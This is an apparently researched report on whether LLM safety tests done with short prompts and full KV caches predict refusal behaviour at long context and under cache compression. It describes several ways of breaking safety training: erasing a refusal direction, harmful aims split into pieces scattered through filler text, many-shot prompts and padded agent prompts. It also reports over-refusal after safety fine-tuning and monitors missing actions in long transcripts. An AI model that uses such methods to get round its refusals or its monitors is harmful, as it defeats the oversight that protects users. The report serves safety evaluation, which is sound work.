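# Language model safety at long context and under KV-cache compression: whether short-context test results hold

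## The KV cache, context length and what a safety test measures

Large language models continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the chat versions to decline harmful requests, and they usually check that training with short prompts, on a model that keeps a complete record of the text it has processed. Deployed models often process long documents, long conversations and logs of their own earlier actions, and the company that runs them may shrink the stored record to save memory. Most direct measurements of whether short-test results hold for models used this way date from 2025 and 2026, and many are in preprints on small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

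The stored record is the key-value cache, or KV cache. It exists because of attention, the operation through which a model uses earlier text.

### Attention, prefill and decode

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built those layers around three further vectors per token: a query, a key and a value, which the layer computes by multiplying the token's vector with learned matrices. Loosely, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what an earlier token offers, and the value is the content that gets passed on. For token *t* the layer computes

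$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

The fraction on the right is the softmax function. It turns the match between the query and each key into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the dot products of long vectors from growing too large, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would stall training. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

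Because the weights sum to one, each added token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose a rule in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) contributes 20 to the denominator and every other token contributes 1. The rule gets 20% of the weight when there are 80 other tokens, but only 0.25% when there are 8,000. Real models have many heads and can learn to score important tokens far higher than this, so this example is no basis for predicting how a particular model will behave, but it shows one reason why length alone might matter.

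A model answers a prompt in two phases, prefill and decode. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with the prompt "Who wrote Hamlet?". During prefill, the model processes all prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer, "William". During decode, it produces the rest one by one, and each new token needs the keys and values of every token before it. These never change, because a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the server can compute them once and keep them in the KV cache. With the cache, a decoding step takes work proportional to the length of the text instead of its square (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*).

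### Why operators compress the cache

The price is memory. For every token the server holds one key and one value, in every layer, for every key-value head. The size of the cache for a text of s tokens is

$$B(s) = 2 \times L \times n_{kv} \times d \times w \times s$$

with L layers, $n_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer, d numbers per vector and w bytes per number. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that turns up in many of the safety experiments, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 dimensions. At the usual 16-bit precision (2 bytes), *KV-LTM* (2026) works this out from the model's configuration file as 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, about 131 KB per token. A text of 128,000 tokens then needs about 17 GB, slightly more than the model's own 8 billion parameters take up at the same precision. One million tokens would need 131 GB.

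The constant depends more on the model's architecture than on its size. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives figures for several designs, and *Minima-KV* (2026) adds Qwen3.6-27B, a newer hybrid in which only 16 of 64 layers use full attention.

| Model | Bytes per token | 128,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 16.8 GB | 131 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 327,680 | 41.9 GB | 328 GB |
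| Llama-3.1-405B | 516,096 | 66.1 GB | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 8.8 GB | 69 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 8.4 GB | 66 GB |

The whole-text columns show the formula's result, even for texts longer than the model accepts. A 27-billion-parameter model can need half the cache of an 8-billion-parameter one, but in every row the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

These figures are for one user. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) calculates that a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each to a 70-billion-parameter model need nearly a terabyte of cache, while an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory. Smaller machines also run out of memory. Mao and colleagues describe a 32-billion-parameter model that crashes on a 24 GB card after writing roughly 24,000 tokens, even with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

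Operators also compress the cache for speed. For each new token, the chip reads the model's weights once for all the users served together, but it must read each user's separate cache in full. Singh derives a crossover length for each type of chip, above which the cache accounts for more of this memory traffic than the weights. Below that length, compressing the cache hardly speeds anything up. Operators therefore stand to gain the most from compression at long contexts, where safety tests are scarce.

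Four things can then happen to the cache, or to the text behind it:

- Quantization: the server stores each number with fewer bits, which rounds it.
- Eviction: the server deletes the entries of tokens that some rule scores as unimportant.
- Merging: the server combines the entries of several tokens into one.
- Compaction: the application replaces older text with a shorter summary, or clears parts of it, and the model continues from what remains.

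In the attention formula, quantization adds small errors to the keys and values, eviction removes terms from the sum, and merging replaces several terms with one. Compaction changes the text itself. (Engineers, including Mao and colleagues, also use "compaction" in a different sense, for repacking the surviving entries into fewer memory blocks.) Other popular techniques include paging, which stores the cache in small blocks to avoid wasting space, and prefix sharing, which reuses the cache of a common opening across requests. Singh classes both as lossless, meaning that they do not change the model's output.

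Designers of lossy methods have mostly checked that answers stay accurate. *AnchorKV* (2026) observes that this focus has left the methods' effect on safety training "largely unexamined".

### Refusals and how tests score them

After its initial training, a language model will continue a harmful request as readily as any other text. Developers add refusals in a later stage by fine-tuning the model on example answers and on preference data, in which people or other models have marked the better of two responses. The model must learn to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything is useless. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the Llama 3 family, therefore tracks both a violation rate and a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. It reports that putting a safety filter on both the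 inputs and outputs of the English-language system cut violations by 86% but raised false refusals by 102%.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts whose answers a judge marks as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model.

The two rates need not add up to 100%. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". They noted that phrase matching cannot show whether the remaining answers are harmful or even coherent, so they ran a separate classifier for that. The distinction matters for compressed models because a badly damaged cache can produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor help for an attacker.

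The ASR also depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers (red teaming is testing by simulated attack) and ran eight harmfulness judges on identical model outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the ASR, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two open-weight models, two attacks and one set of English prompts, so it does not show how large the problem is across the field. Still, it gives enough reason to consider ASRs from different studies hard to compare. The safest comparisons for this report are those in which one team ran the same prompts and the same judge with and without compression.

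Engineers who compress caches more often look at perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts a sample of ordinary text. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Perplexity is averaged over every token of a text that usually contains no harmful request, whereas a refusal can depend on the first few words of an answer. Perplexity can therefore stay almost the same while refusals disappear. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) reports a model that lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

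### The refusal direction

Counting refusals leaves open what inside the model produces them. Arditi and colleagues looked for the answer in the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, just before the model starts its answer. For each layer *l* and token position *i* they subtracted one average from the other:

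$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l),\,\text{harmful}} - \mu_i^{(l),\,\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate direction per layer and position. They kept the candidate that worked best on further instructions. They then erased it from every activation x by replacing x with $x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, and the models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga could be dangerous. Both results held across 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

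These interventions are good evidence that the direction causes refusals rather than just correlating with them. The evidence that there is only one such direction is weaker. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differ, though steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. A compressed model that complies with a harmful request may therefore have failed to represent it as harmful, or may have done so but still not refused.

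For compression research, the direction is mainly useful for measuring how far a compressed context moves a harmful prompt along it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) measured this for a trained compressor that condenses a text into fewer vectors, and found that refusal rates fell while harmful inputs shifted away from the direction.

### From the test to the deployed model

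The rate measured in a safety test applies to the model in the configuration tested. Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of the weights of Llama-2 7B and then measured an attack success rate of 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, removing the system prompt made little difference (79.2% with it, 74.8% without).

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on the attack's goals, the criterion for success and the test conditions. They write the system's response as L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ stands for settings such as the system prompt and temperature, and they omit φ when considering only one configuration. They note that nobody would accept a medical trial that compared three-year survival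 under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Similarly, a test with short prompts and a full cache may not measure the safety of a system with long context and a compressed cache.

Let V(n, c) be the rate of unsafe behaviour at context length n under cache setting c, with the requests, the attack and the judge held fixed. The usual test measures V(short, full). Deployment needs V(long, compressed). The difference between them splits exactly into three parts:

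$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\text{long}, \text{comp}) - V(\text{short}, \text{full}) ={} & \underbrace{V(\text{long}, \text{full}) - V(\text{short}, \text{full})}_{\text{length}} \\
& + \underbrace{V(\text{short}, \text{comp}) - V(\text{short}, \text{full})}_{\text{compression}} \\
& + \underbrace{V(\text{long}, \text{comp}) - V(\text{long}, \text{full}) - V(\text{short}, \text{comp}) + V(\text{short}, \text{full})}_{\text{interaction}}
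\end{aligned}
$$

In a hypothetical example, a model behaves unsafely in 2% of cases on short prompts with a full cache, 5% on long prompts with a full cache, 4% on short prompts with a compressed cache, and 15% on long prompts with a compressed cache. Of the 13-percentage-point increase from the first condition to the last, length alone accounts for 3 points and compression alone for 2. The remaining 8 come from the interaction between them, which a team would miss if it tested length and compression separately.

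Some compression methods make an interaction almost inevitable. Mao and colleagues report results for eviction with a fixed budget of 2,048 tokens. A 500-token safety prompt fits inside that budget, so the method deletes nothing and V(short, compressed) equals V(short, full) by construction. A 32,000-token text keeps only about one entry in sixteen. Any harm from the deletions appears only in the interaction term, and a short-prompt test of the compressed system would miss it. Compaction behaves similarly if it starts only when the context window is nearly full. Quantization rounds entries at any length, so a short test can catch at least part of its effect. In a small check on two models with 4-bit caches, Xu and colleagues found no systematic worsening as they added up to 8,192 tokens of filler.

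The interaction can also be negative. If compression alone pushes the rate close to 100%, extra length can barely raise it further. The interaction is the hardest of the three parts to measure because it combines four estimated rates. With separate samples of equal size and similar spread, its standard error is about twice that of a single rate. Running the same requests in all four conditions usually reduces this error.

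The context length n also leaves out what the context contains. There is no reason to expect a model to behave the same way after a hundred thousand tokens of encyclopedia text as after a hundred thousand tokens of steadily escalating requests. "Serving state" is a working label for the length and content of the context, together with the form in which the server holds the cache when the model answers. It is not an established term, and most studies fix or vary only one part of it at a time.

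## Refusals when the prompt contains long documents

The most direct way to measure the effect of length is to take a request that the model refuses when it appears alone and add a long document to the prompt, leaving the cache uncompressed. If the model then answers, it may have interpreted the request correctly and complied anyway, which is a failure of safety training, or it may have misread the prompt. Misreading can make a model look unsafe, for example when it misses the passage that shows a request is harmful. It can also make a model look safe, because a model that fails to find the dangerous material cannot repeat it. Many test scores do not separate failures of safety training from the effects of misreading.

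### Why length alone could change an answer

Models process long prompts less reliably than short ones, even when the prompts contain nothing harmful. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the prompt, and worse when it was in the middle. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. "Context rot" has since become a common name for the effect.

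One likely cause is the dilution of attention described earlier. A model can offset it by scoring important tokens higher. If one token scores Δ higher than each of n others, its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}$$

To keep that weight constant while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the model must raise Δ by ln 100, or about 4.6. Whether trained models do this has to be tested by experiment.

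*LongGuard* (2026) comes close to isolating dilution, but it tests guard models, which are separate classifiers that operators run beside a chat model to flag unsafe text. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The share of safe texts that they correctly passed fell by only about 1 point, partly because some answers were in the wrong format. Lengthening the unsafe texts with harmless filler reduced detection from 76% to 25%. Repeating the unsafe passage instead, which kept its share of the text constant, reduced detection only from about 85% to 68%. Roughly two thirds of the loss therefore came from dilution, and the rest from length itself or from limits of the context window. Dilution here means a smaller share of the text, which is not quite the same as a smaller share of attention, but the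 result is what one would expect from the formula. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) also varies length and the share of harmful text, because a plain safe-or-unsafe score cannot show where in a long text a model goes wrong.

Position is another candidate. The attention formula by itself contains no word order, so models have to add it. The Llama models and many others use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position m, then

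$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}\, k$$

so the score depends on the distance between two tokens. A text of n tokens contains only n − δ pairs of tokens at distance δ. Even a model trained on long texts therefore sees the longest distances least often, and a model trained on short texts never sees them at all. Developers often stretch a finished model's context window by slowing the rotations down, which brings long distances back into a familiar range but changes the short ones slightly.

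Whether this affects safety is mostly conjecture. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafetyBench*, stretched Llama-2-7B-chat to 16,000 tokens in this way and placed irrelevant text before the multiple-choice questions of an existing safety test. Scores fell as the text got longer. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of stretching the model, and scores would also fall if the model had simply become worse at answering multiple-choice questions.

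Models may also refuse less at long context because they learned to refuse from short examples. In a later version of their study, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long safety examples improved long-context results more than fine-tuning on short ones. This is a good reason to include long examples in safety training, but it is weaker evidence that short examples caused the problem, since training on material that resembles a test usually improves results whatever the original cause.

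### Harmful requests about a document

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 chat models on 1,543 harmful requests, each paired with a related document (5,424 words on average). Crowd workers found the documents by searching the web for keywords such as "fraud" or "self-harm", then wrote three requests for each document in plain language, without jailbreak tricks. The researchers kept the request that seemed most likely to draw an unsafe answer, so the set is harder than ordinary user requests. Not all the requests are dangerous: some ask for ways to launder money, but another asks the model to rewrite an article so that it justifies all wars.

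Each model answered every request twice, once with the request before the document and once with the request after it. Lu and colleagues counted an item as safe only if both answers were safe. For comparison, the models also answered each request without a document.

This makes the comparison slightly unfair, because the long condition gives a model two chances to fail. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, the rate in the long condition would be the square of the rate in the short one. Two answers to the same request probably tend to agree, so scoring alone would usually lower the rate by less than that. The last column of the table shows the square as a rough lower bound.

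| Model | Request alone, % safe | With document, % safe | Short rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.3 | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3 | 48.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 31.3 | 52.1 |
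| GLM-4-Plus | 62.0 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 72.6 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 55.6 | 13.6 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 12.3 | 15.7 |

All 16 models gave fewer safe results with a document. The stricter scoring could account for most or all of the drop for Mixtral, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. It falls far short of explaining the results for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM2.5-7B, which are about 35 to 40 points below even the squared rate. A short test is most misleading for these three models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B ranked second of the eight open-weight models on the requests alone, but seventh with documents.

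Three copies of GPT-4o mini with different roles jointly labelled the answers, and their labels matched human labels on 92% of 500 test answers. The crowd workers who labelled those answers agreed with one another only about 82% of the time before the researchers reviewed the disputed cases. Uncertainty in the labels could explain differences of a few points, but not a fall from 74% to 13%.

Lu and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the document's content and length, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama-3.1 models. For 400 of the requests, they replaced the document with either random words or an unrelated document of the same length. All four models were least safe with the related document. The kind of context made less difference to the Llama models than to the GPT models.

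A second experiment varied document length. The researchers took 200 items with documents of more than 8,000 words, split each document into 100-word paragraphs, and built shorter versions from the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful topic. The safety rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed, so a short test that included one relevant paragraph might have caught most of the problem in these models. The Llama models' safety rates kept falling as the context grew. Relevance is unlikely to explain this continued decline, because the paragraphs added at each step were less relevant than those already included. This is fairly good evidence that length itself matters for the Llama models.

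Lu and colleagues give examples of how the request's placement affects safety, but don't report separate rates for each placement. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B each complied with a harmful request when it came before the document, but answered safely when the same request came after it. The researchers suggest that a model may pay too little attention to the harmfulness of a request that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. If so, the distance weakened the models' attention to harm, but they could still follow the request.

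Other results also suggest that the models had read their prompts well enough. In one case, GPT-4o mini refused a request given without a document, but with a document it listed methods of cyberattack that the document didn't contain. Two prompts that remind the model to be responsible, or to put safety ahead of helpfulness, reversed much of the decline. The stronger prompt raised the long-document rate from 40.4% to 95.2% for GPT-4o and from 13.4% to 84.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that had missed the request would be unlikely to improve this much with a reminder. However, every request in the benchmark is meant to be harmful, so these figures would be just as high if the prompt had made the models refuse nearly everything.

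### Misreading and missing text in LongSafetyBench

The earlier LongSafetyBench makes it easier to tell reading failures from unsafe answers in at least some of its tasks. It contains about 1,200 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, and most answer options represent particular kinds of behaviour. In one task, Huang and colleagues planted a harmful statement in an unrelated long text and asked a question about it. The model could choose an invented answer, deny that the text contained the statement, repeat the statement, or identify it and object to it, and only the last option counts as safe.

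Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B had the same safety score on this task, each giving the safe answer 41% of the time, but for different reasons. Llama located the statement in 82% of cases and repeated it without objection in half of those. Claude chose an answer that acknowledged the statement in only 41% of cases, but objected in essentially all of those.

In a further check with GPT-4 Turbo, Huang and colleagues planted either a harmless recommendation for a day in San Francisco or a recommendation to commit a crime there. The model found the harmless sentence but was much more likely to report the criminal one as missing. They conclude that models tend to ignore harmful content in long texts, but the model may also have noticed the sentence and avoided repeating it by denying that it was there. The benchmark scores such a denial as a reading failure.

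Across all ten tasks, the share of safe answers ranged from 27% for GLM-4-9B to 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These averages are harder to interpret than the individual tasks. One task is a medical quiz, which mostly measures whether the model knows or can look up the right answer. Another is a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful compliance and tends to grow more effective, following a power law, as examples are added. Huang and colleagues also counted any answer they could not match to one of the choices as the worst option. GLM-4-9B scored 1% on the medical quiz, where random guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so a formatting problem seems a better explanation than dangerous medical advice.

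The benchmark's texts average 41,889 words, or roughly 55,000 tokens, but models did not always receive the full text. In the 2024 version, the researchers removed the middle of any input that exceeded a model's context window. In the main run of the later version, they cut inputs to 32,000 tokens in the same way, and they reported separate scores at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The crime novels in two of the tasks average 93,250 words, so a 32,000-token limit keeps only about a quarter of a novel of that length, and the removed part may include the crime.

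The texts with planted statements run up to 100,000 tokens, and the statements are spread evenly from beginning to end. Keeping only the first and last 16,000 tokens removes half of the possible positions in a 64,000-token text and about two thirds in a 100,000-token text. If the cut removes the planted statement, a model that reports no such statement is right, but the scoring counts its answer as a failure. The 32,000-token run therefore supports conclusions only about inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, some with the middle removed, and not about models that read 42,000 words.

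Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 11,000 long examples from four of the tasks, and its average share of safe answers rose from 38% to 74%. The share also rose a great deal on some tasks absent from the training data. But on a task that requires picking out the harmful statements from a mixed set, it fell from 14% to 1%, even though the training data included that task. The model had become much more likely to choose a safe-looking option without becoming better at telling harmful from harmless text.

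### Harmful aims that a model must infer

In the tests above, the harmful request or statement is explicit. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested harmful requests that the model has to piece together. They took 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and divided each into two to four pieces, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the pieces through filler text from old books and ended the prompt with a neutral instruction to combine the information. In a control condition, the text contained the complete request in one piece. They ran both versions with no filler, with 16,000 tokens and with 64,000 tokens.

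An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the answer fully complied with the harmful request, counted as unsafe. The resulting safety ratio can exceed the refusal rate because it counts partial help as safe. The table gives this ratio as a percentage for the 15 models. The figures for inferred aims are averages over three ways of dividing the request, which differ in how much reasoning the model needs to combine the pieces.

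| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64k | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 16k | Inferred, 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 100 | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 53 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 100 | 99 | 89 | 67 | 48 |
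| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100 | 99 | 58 | 45 | 45 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 97 | 33 | 27 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 92 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 91 | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 91 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |

Most of the gap was present without long context. With no filler, the models were on average 44 percentage points less safe when they had to infer the aim. At 64,000 tokens the gap was 53 points, so the long context added about 8, nearly all of it by 16,000 tokens. The effect of length varied widely between models. Between no filler and 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safety fell by 51 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by only 4, while Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash became safer. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which padded the prompts of AI agents, likewise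 found that refusals rose in some models and fell in others at the same length.

Fu and colleagues repeated the test on all 520 AdvBench requests with three of the models, GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. When the models had to infer the aim, their average safety ratio fell from 81% with no filler to 57% at 16,000 tokens and 47% at 64,000. When the request was stated, the ratio stayed at 97% or above. This rules out an unlucky choice of 100 requests as the cause of the earlier result. However, these three models are among those most affected by length, so their steep decline is not typical of models in general.

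Weaker reading is a poor explanation for the decline because it would raise the score in this test. A model that fails to put the pieces together cannot fulfil the request, so the judge would count its answer as safe. Fu and colleagues also tested reading directly by giving three of the models harmless aims split up in the same way. The models reconstructed these aims in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. On harmful aims, Gemini 3 Flash had a safety ratio between 2% and 14% at 64,000 tokens, depending on how the pieces fitted together. The researchers found little sign of a lost-in-the-middle effect when they moved the pieces to different positions.

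The same check casts some doubt on the reassuring results for stated requests. When a harmless request appeared in the text as a single piece, GPT-oss-20b found and used it in 95% of cases with no filler, but in only 75% at 64,000 tokens. The model's 99% safety ratio for stated harmful requests at that length may therefore come partly from requests it overlooked. The 75% is a rough figure, since the accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests the harmless set was small. Poor reading might also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B appeared to become safer with length, but Fu and colleagues did not run the harmless control on those models.

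It is also unclear how much a successful attack would help an attacker. The scattered pieces may contain specific technical details, so an answer that fulfils the harmful request can largely repeat material already in the prompt. The test is therefore better evidence of whether models recognise a harmful aim than of how much new, dangerous information they would reveal.

More reasoning before the answer helped considerably. GPT-oss-120b lets the user set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. With no filler, its safety ratio for inferred aims was 72%, 91% and 92% at these settings. At 64,000 tokens it was 12%, 40% and 63%. The drop from the longer context shrank from 60 percentage points at low effort to 29 at high effort. An operator who lowers reasoning effort from high to medium to save money may see little difference in a short safety test but a large one with long documents.

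To find the reason, Fu and colleagues examined what GPT-oss-20b wrote in its reasoning at 16,000 tokens. At low reasoning effort, the model combined the pieces but did not recognise the result as harmful in 73% of cases. In another 20%, it showed some concern but complied anyway. At high effort, these shares fell to 13% and 10%. Most failures at low effort were therefore failures to recognise harm rather than decisions to ignore it. However, a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer, and Fu and colleagues caution that better recognition may not fully explain the improvement.

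Additional safety training worked less well. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, fine-tuned with methods called SafePATH and STAR-1, fulfilled none of the stated harmful requests. When the harmful aim had to be inferred, 18% of SafePATH's answers and 45% of STAR-1's were still unsafe, compared with 66% for the original model. Both versions also refused far more harmless prompts, 41.2% for SafePATH and 36.4% for STAR-1, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

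## Refusals and rule-following in long conversations and agent runs

In most of the experiments with long documents, the added text reached the model in a single message. A deployed model's context more often fills up gradually, with the user's messages, the model's own replies and, if the model works as an agent, the output of its tools. (An agent is a model that runs in a loop: it calls a tool such as a search engine or a file reader, reads the result and chooses the next step.)

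A long session can differ from a short safety test in up to three ways. The context contains more tokens, the information arrives over many turns with the model's own replies in between, and the user may adapt each message to the previous reply, as an attacker would. Many tests change two or three of these at once, so it is unclear which one caused a higher failure rate.

### More tokens in an agent's prompt

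*When Refusals Fail* comes closest to changing only the number of tokens. The researchers added padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents carry out multi-step tasks with simulated tools. One such task is to generate a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. The researchers used the easiest version of the 44 public tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would come from the padding rather than from the difficulty of the task. They measured how often the agent refused and how much of each task it completed. These are the results with random tokens placed after the task:

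| Model | Stated context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | From 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% without padding, 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Slightly lower up to 50,000 tokens, then a jump near the limit | Falls by 10 points |
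| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper's abstract reports a drop to about 10%, but its results section describes a drop by half.

Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 it could not complete even the harmless tasks, so neither figure means that it did more harm at long context. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose, but its score on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered the refusals. At 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less than at 200,000, although its abilities had declined further. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a worrying pattern for safety, refusing slightly fewer of the harmful tasks and completing slightly more of them with up to 50,000 tokens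 of padding.

GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful work when the padding was fiction, followed by encyclopedia text on a related topic, random tokens, and finally other tasks that it had to ignore. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. That arrangement is closer to a long session in which a new request arrives at the end, so the figures in the table may overstate how much length alone would reduce a working agent's performance.

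An agent may also refuse late, after making several tool calls instead of as soon as it reads the task. By then it may already have gathered information or contacted an outside service. A chat test cannot reveal late refusals, because a model without tools takes no actions before it replies. Late refusals made up a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Part of that growth may reflect the drop in Grok 4 Fast's immediate refusals. Late refusals are a reason to monitor an agent's actions while it works, but Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that models used as monitors miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts.

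The researchers also caution that some refusals may have come from safety filters rather than the models. They accessed most of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and any provider may run its own filter. A customer of the same service would want a test to include the filters, but the filters make it hard to attribute a change in refusals to the model's training.

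### Rules that fade as a conversation continues

Padding is a crude substitute for a real session because the model wrote none of it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) instead had models work through a scripted conversation about a failing web application. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something, such as starting every response with "STATUS:", and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against each rule. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials, usually 30 for each combination of model, length and condition.

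Gamage's main claim is that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation gets longer, but keep following requirements. The headline figures are for Mistral Large 3, which avoided bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the required incident number every time. Gamage reports results for each rule for only four models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke no rules at any length without extra tools, and broke a rule only twice in 185 trials with them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the other three models followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, without extra tools.

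| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 |
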